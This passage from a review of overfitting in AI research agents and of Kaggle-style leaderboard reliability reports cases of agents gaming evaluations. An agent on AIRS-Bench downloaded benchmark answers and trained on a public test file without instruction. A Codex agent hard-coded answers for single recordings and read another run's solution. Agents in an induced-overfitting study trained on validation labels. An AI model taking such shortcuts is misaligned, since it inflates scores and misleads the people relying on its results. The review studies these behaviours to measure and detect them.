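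Reuse was also modest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent on one processor can test only 1 to 20 candidates a day in a contest that needs heavy computing, so eight processors would test at most about 480 in 72 hours. They expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

After 24 hours, the submitted program was about 4 percentile points worse than the best candidate by test score, and the gap was slightly smaller after 72. This gap isn't directly comparable to the 9 to 13 points in AIRA-dojo, which are medal rates on other contests with a weaker language model. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) offers a closer comparison, with 1,125 runs on all 75 MLE-bench contests. The agents produced at least one candidate good enough for a medal in 830 runs, but before a final review of the candidates they had chosen a medal-winning one in only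 789, a loss of 41 runs, or 3.6 points of medal rate. The review cut the loss to 23 runs, or 2.0 points. Recent agents seem to lose much less at the final choice than those of 2025, though this experiment used newer models and different contests as well as better selection.

Adapting to scores also brought real gains. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' full system reached a percentile rank of 76.0 after 72 hours, compared with 65.2 when its eight workers started afresh each time instead of building on earlier programs.

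Hidden labels protect a test set only if the answers are not available elsewhere. The same agent, with Gemini 3.0 or 3.1 as its language model, also worked on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and beat the best published result on 11. The team then read all the code and found problems in five of the 11, though nobody had told the agent to cheat. On a benchmark of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data from the internet and built a table of test questions and their answers. This gave it a perfect score, compared with a published best of 0.78. On a pronoun-resolution task, it trained on a public file that the benchmark used as its test set. The six results without problems were mostly on molecular and forecasting tasks, where the agent had to train its models from scratch.

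### Longer loops

Most of these searches tested at most a few hundred candidates. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran 500-step loops in which a language model edited a training program and kept each edit that improved a score. By step 300, the improvement in that score was on average 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvement on separate evaluations. The language model continued to change different lines of code, but the number of distinct ideas behind its edits fell by 50 to 70%.

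He and colleagues interpret the difference between the two improvements as overfitting to the score inside the loop. However, they deliberately took the separate evaluations from other sources. In one task, the loop improved a small model's accuracy on grade-school word problems, while the evaluation used science questions and harder mathematics. A real improvement in arithmetic might not carry over fully to either, so the difference mixes overfitting with distribution shift. The loss of variety is also weak evidence of overfitting to particular examples, because Mania and colleagues found that similar models slow such overfitting, and an agent that repeats the same ideas probably produces similar models.

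### Passing a strategy through 32 tokens

Arora and Zhang argued that a method with a short description cannot contain much information from the test set. Unlike human researchers, who can't forget what they have seen, an AI agent starts with no memory of earlier runs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the argument on eight tasks. An agent called the explorer edited a training program and submitted models for scoring, for up to several hundred rounds. The validation examples were not on its machine, and it saw only a score for each model. The researchers measured the models' actual performance on a held-out set of the same size, drawn from the same distribution.

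| Task | Validation examples |
|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 25,000 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 |
| Training an image generator | 5,000 |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 5,000 |
| Training a language model | 5 million tokens |

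The explorer's validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight tasks. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, another agent read its records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data, without the validation set or the explorer's code. One 63-token summary for CIFAR-10 lists the layers of a small image network, the optimiser's settings and the batch size, and includes an instruction to leave out data augmentation.

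The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result in 38 of 41 cases, at both summary lengths. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues also gave the reproducer a blank summary on six tasks. It then did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. A language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices still worked when summarized in 16 tokens but failed in eight, when details such as the batch size were left out.

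The 5% margin is a loose test of small differences. It is relative, so at 94% accuracy a reproducer could be 4.7 percentage points worse and still pass. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the union bound over all possible 32-token messages limits the reproducer's error in measured accuracy to about 20 points with 5,000 validation examples and about 6 points with 50,000. The bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although nearly all are nonsense, and it covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. For ordinary search, the closeness of the explorer's two curves is therefore better evidence against overfitting than the compression is.

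### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues got a much tighter guarantee by reporting to the explorer only whether each submitted model had beaten the best so far. This version of the Ladder reveals less than Blum and Hardt's original, which shows a rounded score.

As in the proof for the original Ladder, the union bound covers every record of feedback that the explorer could have received. Here a record is a string of yes and no answers, and it leads to one definite model once one fixes the training data and the explorer's random choices. With at most T submissions, the first is always an improvement on nothing, so the j-th improvement can arise in at most

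N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

ways, with C(a, b) as in the pass@k formula. If the organiser allows at most K improvements and divides the 5% risk of error equally among them, the score at the j-th improvement is within

ε_j = √( ln(2·N_j·K / 0.05) / (2n) )

of the truth for all j at once, where n is the number of validation examples. Bertran and colleagues set T = 50 and K = 7 in advance. With n = 5,000, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, where N_1 = 1, and 4.7 points at the seventh, where there are about 14 million possible strings. The general √(k/n) rule gives 10 points for 50 adaptive submissions, before constants.

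A sharper inequality roughly halves the margin for accuracies far from 50%. On CIFAR-10, where measured accuracy was 93.9%, the margin shrinks from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below and 2.0 points above. Across the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margin.

On all eight tasks, the explorer's held-out results with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded its results with full scores, in three runs of each. This supports Blum and Hardt's informal argument that developers mostly act on whether a model is clearly better, at least for this agent and a budget of 50 submissions.

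Both kinds of compression assume that the agent knows only what the experimenters tell it about the validation data, but contamination of its training data may make this false for well-known benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the problem, forbade pretrained models on ImageNet, and recommend repeating the work on newer data. Their held-out sets would not reveal contamination, since these usually came from the same standard evaluation data as the validation sets. The agent also knows which techniques have done well on CIFAR-10 over the years, which Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee must not know.

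### Overfitting on purpose

To check that compression can fail, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer the validation examples with their labels and told it that its only objective was to maximise validation accuracy. They also reduced the validation set on five tasks, to 200 examples for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet, and added wrong labels on two of those tasks. The agents soon trained on the validation examples directly. At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

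A fresh agent given a 128-token summary could not reproduce these gains, and its results followed the held-out scores instead. When a shortfall of more than 5% counted as a warning, the test flagged all 38 overfitted cases and 6 of the other 64 (100% sensitivity and 91% specificity).

Compression therefore looks promising as a way to detect an agent that has seen the answers. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether compression can detect adaptive overfitting through scores, because the explorers trained on the labels themselves and the resulting gaps were large. The 5% test would usually miss a gain of one or two points from repeated scoring.

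### Two coding agents with the same instructions

Bertran and colleagues used only Claude models. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, compared two commercial agents on a task from a real app that helps people memorise the Quran. The agent had to write a program that takes a speech recogniser's transcript, decides which verses the user recited and divides the text between them, or rejects the recording if it contains no recitation. The score is the sum of three kinds of error, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2.0. Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) each had three runs of at most an hour or 30 experiments.

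The first study had no held-out data. Each agent improved its program on the same 258 recordings that determined its score, and after each experiment it received a report giving the correct verse numbers for every recording the program got wrong. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078 (lower is better). Codex reached 0.007, but its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, some of them answers to single recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none. After 13 experiments, Codex had a much smaller lead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044.

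For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues let the agents optimise on 151 recordings and kept 107 for a final test. They removed the answers from the reports, told both agents about the held-out recordings, and gave each run a clean copy of the files. They made the last change after a Codex run read another run's unfinished solution through the shared version history.

| Run | Experiments | Score on the optimised recordings | Score on the held-out recordings |
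|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

Neither agent wrote answers into its code this time. Codex's outlier of 0.588 comes from one recording that its program should have rejected. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so this single mistake added 0.5 to the score. Without the mistake, Codex averaged 0.085 on the held-out recordings and Claude Code 0.121. The researchers had predicted that Codex would show a much larger gap between its scores on the optimised and held-out recordings, and it did, averaging 0.231 compared with Claude Code's 0.052. Without the mistake, Codex's gap would be about 0.064. Pushing the score on the optimised recordings almost to zero did not worsen Codex's results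 on new ones, where its best score was hardly better than Claude Code's.

Three runs of each product on one task cannot establish how either usually behaves. Four things changed between the studies, so the results also cannot show whether hiding the answers or announcing the held-out set stopped the memorisation.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the search could learn | Validation examples | Result |
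|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | a score | about 600 at most | accuracy about 3 points too high |
| Toledo and colleagues | a score from the agent's own code | varied by contest | 9 to 13 points of medal rate lost |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | a score on fixed, hidden labels | 10% of the labelled data | still improving after 72 hours |
| Bertran and colleagues, main runs | a score or one bit | 5,000 or more | two curves close together |
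| Bertran and colleagues, induced overfitting | examples and labels | as few as 200 | over 10% too good in 38 of 102 cases |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | a score and the missed answers | 258 | one agent copied 19 to 41 answers |

Overfitting depends most on whether the agents have access to the labels. In all the extreme cases, they could read the labels in the validation files, in an error report or on the internet. In three of Bertran and colleagues' tasks, only this access and the instructions changed, and the agents still ended up training on the validation data. Agents that received only a score from an outside program did nothing comparable.

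The effect of instructions is harder to judge. Bertran and colleagues changed the prompt's wording and the agent's access together, so their results do not show how an aggressive prompt would affect an agent that sees only scores. In the first recitation study, two agents with identical instructions behaved in opposite ways, and the agent in AIRA2 took shortcuts without being told to.

The size of the validation set partly explains why the Leiden study and the main runs of Bertran and colleagues reached different results. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 1.6 points for 500 examples and 0.5 for 5,000, so luck and adaptation can both inflate scores less on the larger set. Schröder and colleagues also averaged 100 runs per dataset, enough to detect an effect of half a point. Bertran and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, since they had only a few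 runs per task.

These results also bear on the MLE-bench entries whose search used test scores. These agents see scores but not answers, so in a contest with thousands of test examples, their scores should be inflated only slightly unless the search is very long. In the kidney contest, whose rebuilt test set has three images, even a short search could find a winning submission by luck.

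## What a leaderboard rank leaves out

Luck inflates a winner's score even when nobody has adapted to the test set. Suppose 1,000 teams each submit one model with a true accuracy of 90%, and the test set has 10,000 examples. Each score then has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and the highest of 1,000 independent scores is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 91%, one percentage point above its true accuracy. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, get 90.96% from an exact calculation. Their title refers to an imaginary contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but with 1,000 entrants there is an 18% chance that somebody will.

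### How much of a winning score is luck

The size of the test set affects the expected top score more here than the number of teams does. With 3,000 examples instead of 10,000, the expected top score is 91.7%, and with 1,000 it is 92.9%. On 3,000 examples, increasing the number of teams from 1,000 to 5,000 raises it only to 92.0%. This much luck can hide real progress. On 3,000 examples, a newcomer with a true accuracy of 91.1% would count as significantly better than any one of the 1,000 teams, but would have only about a one-in-ten chance of reaching the expected top score.

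With 3,000 test examples, the top score is 1.7 points higher than the best team's true accuracy if all the teams are equally good and err independently. Real teams differ in skill and tend to make the same mistakes, and both reduce this gap. It is 1.3 points if the teams' true accuracies range evenly over 2.5 points, 1.4 points if their mistakes are as alike as Mania and colleagues found for ImageNet models, and 1.0 point if both hold. The team that comes first may also not be the best one, in which case its true accuracy is even lower.

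Møllersen and Holsbø also used old Kaggle leaderboards to estimate the best team's true performance. They looked for a set of true performances, closer together than the observed scores, that would typically produce the recorded top score in a simulated contest. In a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test examples, the top accuracy was 91.16%, and they estimated the best team's true accuracy at 90.50%. The correction is small, but about a quarter of the teams scored above 90.50%, and 921 teams scored within the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner's score.

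Their analysis of the cassava contest, which is also part of MLE-bench, gave a different result. With about 15,000 test images, the winner's accuracy of 91.32% has a 95% interval from 90.9% to 91.8%. The runner-up's 90.43% is well below that interval, so the lead is unlikely to be due to luck.

In a melanoma recognition contest, fewer than 2% of the 7,687 test images showed a melanoma, so the AUC depended mainly on about 130 cases. The winning AUC was 0.949, which Møllersen and Holsbø's method corrects to 0.899. They acknowledge that this correction is probably too large because it treats the entries as independent. In simulations of accuracy where the true value was known, the method instead removed only part of the inflation in the winning score.

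Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared noise with the winner's lead in eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They measured noise as the spread, across entries, of the difference between public and private scores, and the lead as the gap between the best entry and the one at the edge of the top 10%. In five contests, including those on lung cancer and brain haemorrhage, the noise was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the lead. Only the contests on Covid-19 and on outlining nerves had a winner clearly ahead of the entry at the edge of the top 10%.

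This comparison somewhat overstates the doubt. One entry's public and private scores come from different examples, whereas the winner and its rivals were all scored on the same private examples, so much of the luck in their scores is shared and cancels out when they are compared. But the margins at the top are often far smaller than the gap to the top 10%. *Classifier uncertainty* notes that accuracies on Kaggle sometimes differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is fewer than ten examples in a test set of 10,000.

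### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

A contest's organisers also choose the scoring formula, the test cases and the experts who label them, and other reasonable choices can produce a different winner. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 contests, whose tasks had a median of only 20 test cases. It also recomputed the rankings under different rules for 56 tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline a structure in a medical image.

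One common measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest distance between the program's outline and the expert's. A variant ignores the most extreme 5% of distances, so that one stray point cannot ruin a score. In one task, the program that came last of ten under the original measure came first under the variant. Rankings also depended on which expert labelled the images. In 13 comparisons between two experts who had labelled the same images, switching experts changed the ranking in 15% of cases under the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, and in 62% under the Hausdorff variant.

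Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how much rankings depend on the test cases by drawing 1,000 new test sets from each original one, with replacement, and ranking the programs again. First place was stable in only 21% of the tasks with the Dice coefficient and 11% with the Hausdorff distance. Some contests also ignored missing results when they averaged a team's scores. A quarter of the 419 losing programs would have won if their developers had submitted only the results for cases that went well. Most of these findings reflect very small test sets, so they are weak evidence about a Kaggle contest with thousands of images, but they are relevant to the tiny kidney test set in MLE-bench.

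When a leaderboard averages ranks over several tasks, the order of two teams can also depend on who else takes part. Suppose team A beats team B on two of three tasks. With no other entrants, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two more teams join, finishing behind both A and B on the tasks A won, and between B and A on the task B won. A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now wins, although neither team's results have changed.

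*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on outlining structures in dental scans, acknowledging this weakness. To limit it, the organisers counted only each team's latest submission. They later found identical scores from supposedly separate accounts and removed the duplicates. Luo and colleagues' overall score for the AgentDS contest, which averages rank-based scores over 17 problems, has the same weakness.

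### Who the human competitors were

A percentile rank compares a system only with whoever submitted an entry. AgentDS had more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people in 29 teams submitted anything. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would have ranked 14th with a single prompt per problem.

Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) give a similar warning about their own results in *AGENTGA*. Their system, AgentGA, launches a series of coding agents, most of which can build on the files of earlier ones. Across 16 old Kaggle contests on tabular data, it beat 71.1% of teams on average. Tan and colleagues point out that these teams include serious competitors, casual entrants and people who submitted the output of automated tools, in proportions that vary by contest.

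One of their baselines, AutoGluon, trains and combines standard models automatically, without a language model. With one of its preset configurations, it beat an average of 57.9% of the teams, so anyone who runs ordinary software can do "better than most humans" on these contests. That average covers a wide range of results, from 3.5% to 97.0% of teams beaten.

The percentage also depends on which entries the researcher counts. A system ranked 900th of 3,000 beats 70% of the field. If 1,000 of the teams below it submitted only the sample file and the researcher leaves them out, it beats 55%. Møllersen and Holsbø left out teams that scored below chance in the obesity and cassava contests. Copied code lowers the percentage by filling the upper part of the ranking with near-identical entries, as in the knee challenge.

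When scores are this crowded, a submission's rank can change a lot while its score hardly changes. For four of their results, Tan and colleagues submitted to Kaggle each successive solution that had led to the result and recorded where it would have placed. The table shows some of the changes in two of the contests.

| Contest | Earlier score | Later score | Earlier rank | Later rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
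| Playground S3E24 (higher is better) | 0.87139 | 0.87401 | 557 | 363 |
| Playground S3E24 (higher is better) | 0.87862 | 0.87898 | 123 | 18 |
| TPS July 2021 (lower is better) | 0.25063 | 0.24775 | 880 | 880 |
| TPS July 2021 (lower is better) | 0.24775 | 0.34397 | 880 | 1,105 |

A leaderboard rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In Playground S3E24, a score gain of 0.00036 raised a submission's rank by 105 places, which under Kaggle's usual rules would have turned a bronze medal into a silver. In the July 2021 contest, the teams around rank 880 were further apart, so an improvement eight times as large didn't change the rank, and a 39% larger error lowered it by 225 places. In AgentDS, which had a small field, four AI systems with overall scores between 0.325 and 0.415 would each have come 11th, because no team had a score in that range.

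### Unequal resources and old records

A leaderboard records a team's score but not its hours of work, its hardware or the data it added. Three Kaggle Grandmasters won the melanoma contest by combining many models and using extra images from earlier years' contests. In MLE-bench, limits on time, hardware and training data put an agent at a disadvantage, but it benefits from newer software and any published solutions it has learned. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen complete solution code for some of the 16 contests. Nobody has a way to add up these advantages and handicaps, so an agent's rank could be too high or too low.

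Resources differ just as much between AI systems. AgentGA outranked the older agent AIDE on 14 of the 16 contests using the same language model, but AIDE ran at its default of 20 steps and used roughly a thousandth of the tokens. Tan and colleagues also gave a single agent the full allowance of 180 attempts in one long session. It usually stopped early, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments, and beat 61.2% of the teams on average. AgentGA beat 71.1%, but it ran 4.7 times as many experiments at 20.7 times the language-model cost, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two percentages includes zero. AgentGA's search still cost only about $10 per contest in language-model fees.

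The top score on a closed leaderboard is the best result of its time, and it stays fixed while methods improve. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in one year. A rank on a closed leaderboard can therefore rise just because time has passed. Against the same human scores on the 16 tabular contests, AIDE beat 51.4% of teams when its developers ran it with GPT-4 Turbo and 57.6% when Tan and colleagues ran it with a 2026 model.

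A gold-medal score on an old contest does not show that a system matches today's experts, who, like the system, would have newer tools than the original contestants and could read their solutions.

### Whether the winner is useful

The Netflix Prize is the best-known case of a sponsor not using the winning system. In 2009 Netflix paid the million dollars to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team whose predictions had an error 10.06% lower than those of Netflix's own system. A rival team, The Ensemble, matched that result on the hidden test set but lost because it submitted its entry about 20 minutes later. Two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained on the company's blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy had not seemed worth the engineering work needed to run the final system. Netflix did use two of the 107 algorithms in an interim winner's blend, after adapting them to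 handle more than five billion ratings instead of the competition's 100 million. By then the company was also moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, which made predicted star ratings less important.

The contest therefore produced something useful, but the gain came from a simple part of an early entry, and the last few points of improvement had little practical value. Some organisers pay separately for qualities that a score does not measure. *Segmentation of human functional tissue units* reports that in a Kaggle contest on kidney tissue, the three highest-scoring teams shared $32,000, while a panel of judges awarded another $28,000 for scientific value, innovation and team diversity.

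Winning models can also do worse on data from a new place or time. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* describes a 2026 contest on detecting illegal waste dumping, in which the organisers graded the entries on an ordinary test set and a separate challenge set. All the entries did acceptably on the test set. On the challenge set, only one beat random guessing on accuracy, and none beat it on F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

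The same review reports that models do worse on a disaster when they have no labelled examples from it. In BRIGHT, a collection of satellite images from 14 disasters, models are scored on how well the areas of damage they predict overlap with the true ones. Models that had labelled examples from the test disaster scored around 50% on average, while those that had none scored below 40%. Adding a few labelled examples recovered 4 to 6 points. Many studies in the field would miss this drop because they take their training and test images from the same area.

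Varoquaux and Cheplygina found a related pattern in 478 studies that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Studies with more patients, which are closer to hospital conditions, tended to report lower accuracy. Models can also learn to detect signs of treatment that a new patient would not yet have. For example, some chest X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung include the drain that doctors inserted to treat it.

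In a Kaggle lung-cancer contest, two of the ten models that did best on the final test set had done worse than random guessing on the public set, according to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*. The public set had only 198 patients, and its log-loss score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a handful of patients may have caused the poor scores. A hospital choosing among the ten models would have no good way to tell whether to expect results like those on the public set or those on the final set.

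A system can miss a difference between its training data and the test data while it searches for better solutions. In the July 2021 Kaggle contest, AgentGA improved its validation score by 10% over 14 generations, while the share of teams it beat fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. It had validated on randomly chosen rows from the training period, but the test data came from the following months. Tan and colleagues suggest that this mismatch contributed to the decline, though they did not rerun the search with a split by date.

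### What to report with a rank

Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend at least several hundred test examples, ideally thousands, and a confidence interval on every reported score. Few organisers have followed such advice. Only 6% of the tasks surveyed by Maier-Hein and colleagues came with any information about statistical tests. Where one class is rare, as in the melanoma contest, the precision of a score depends more on the number of rare cases than on the total. When two systems are tested on the same examples, as with the MNIST digits, an interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than a separate interval for each. With a very large test set, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Varoquaux and Cheplygina suggest testing whether the improvement exceeds a threshold that would matter in practice.

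A leaderboard rank doesn't show how many attempts were scored. If a researcher scores 20 models with the same true accuracy of 90% on 10,000 test examples and reports the best result, luck alone adds about 0.6 percentage points. Tan and colleagues avoided this in their main results by having AgentGA choose solutions by validation score and sending the selected solution for each contest to Kaggle only after every run had ended.

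Readers can interpret AgentGA's comparison with AIDE only because Tan and colleagues reported the tokens, experiments and cost for both systems. Readers also need to know when the contest took place, when the language model was released, and what outside solutions or data the system could consult. Without the dates, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from better methods or newer tools.

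A leaderboard rank does not show how a method compares with a strong current baseline. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents try to improve machine-learning methods. Instead of using frozen human scores, the team reran at least three strong human methods for each of its 140 tasks, in the same code that the agent edits. If a rerun method does not reproduce its published performance, the team revises the task. The best human method gets a score of 0.5, and an agent has to do well in several settings to exceed it. Baselines should also include older and simpler methods. In one comparison that Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite, neural networks did no better than support vector machines, a much older technique, at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

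*Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes a contest to predict from medical scans whether a tumour was linked to the virus HPV. The team that led the public leaderboard with a perfect AUC of 1.0 finished last on the private one with 0.52, barely better than guessing. A private test set drawn at random from the same source can reveal this kind of overfitting, but it would not have revealed the failure in the waste-dumping contest. The private set should therefore come from another place or a later date, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend holding out several whole datasets.

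The building-damage review describes a test in which developers freeze their systems before an independent body reveals the tasks. The body runs every system in the same way, then publishes the tasks so that others can check the results. A government agency choosing a supplier might never publish them, which keeps the test usable for longer but prevents outside researchers from verifying the scores.
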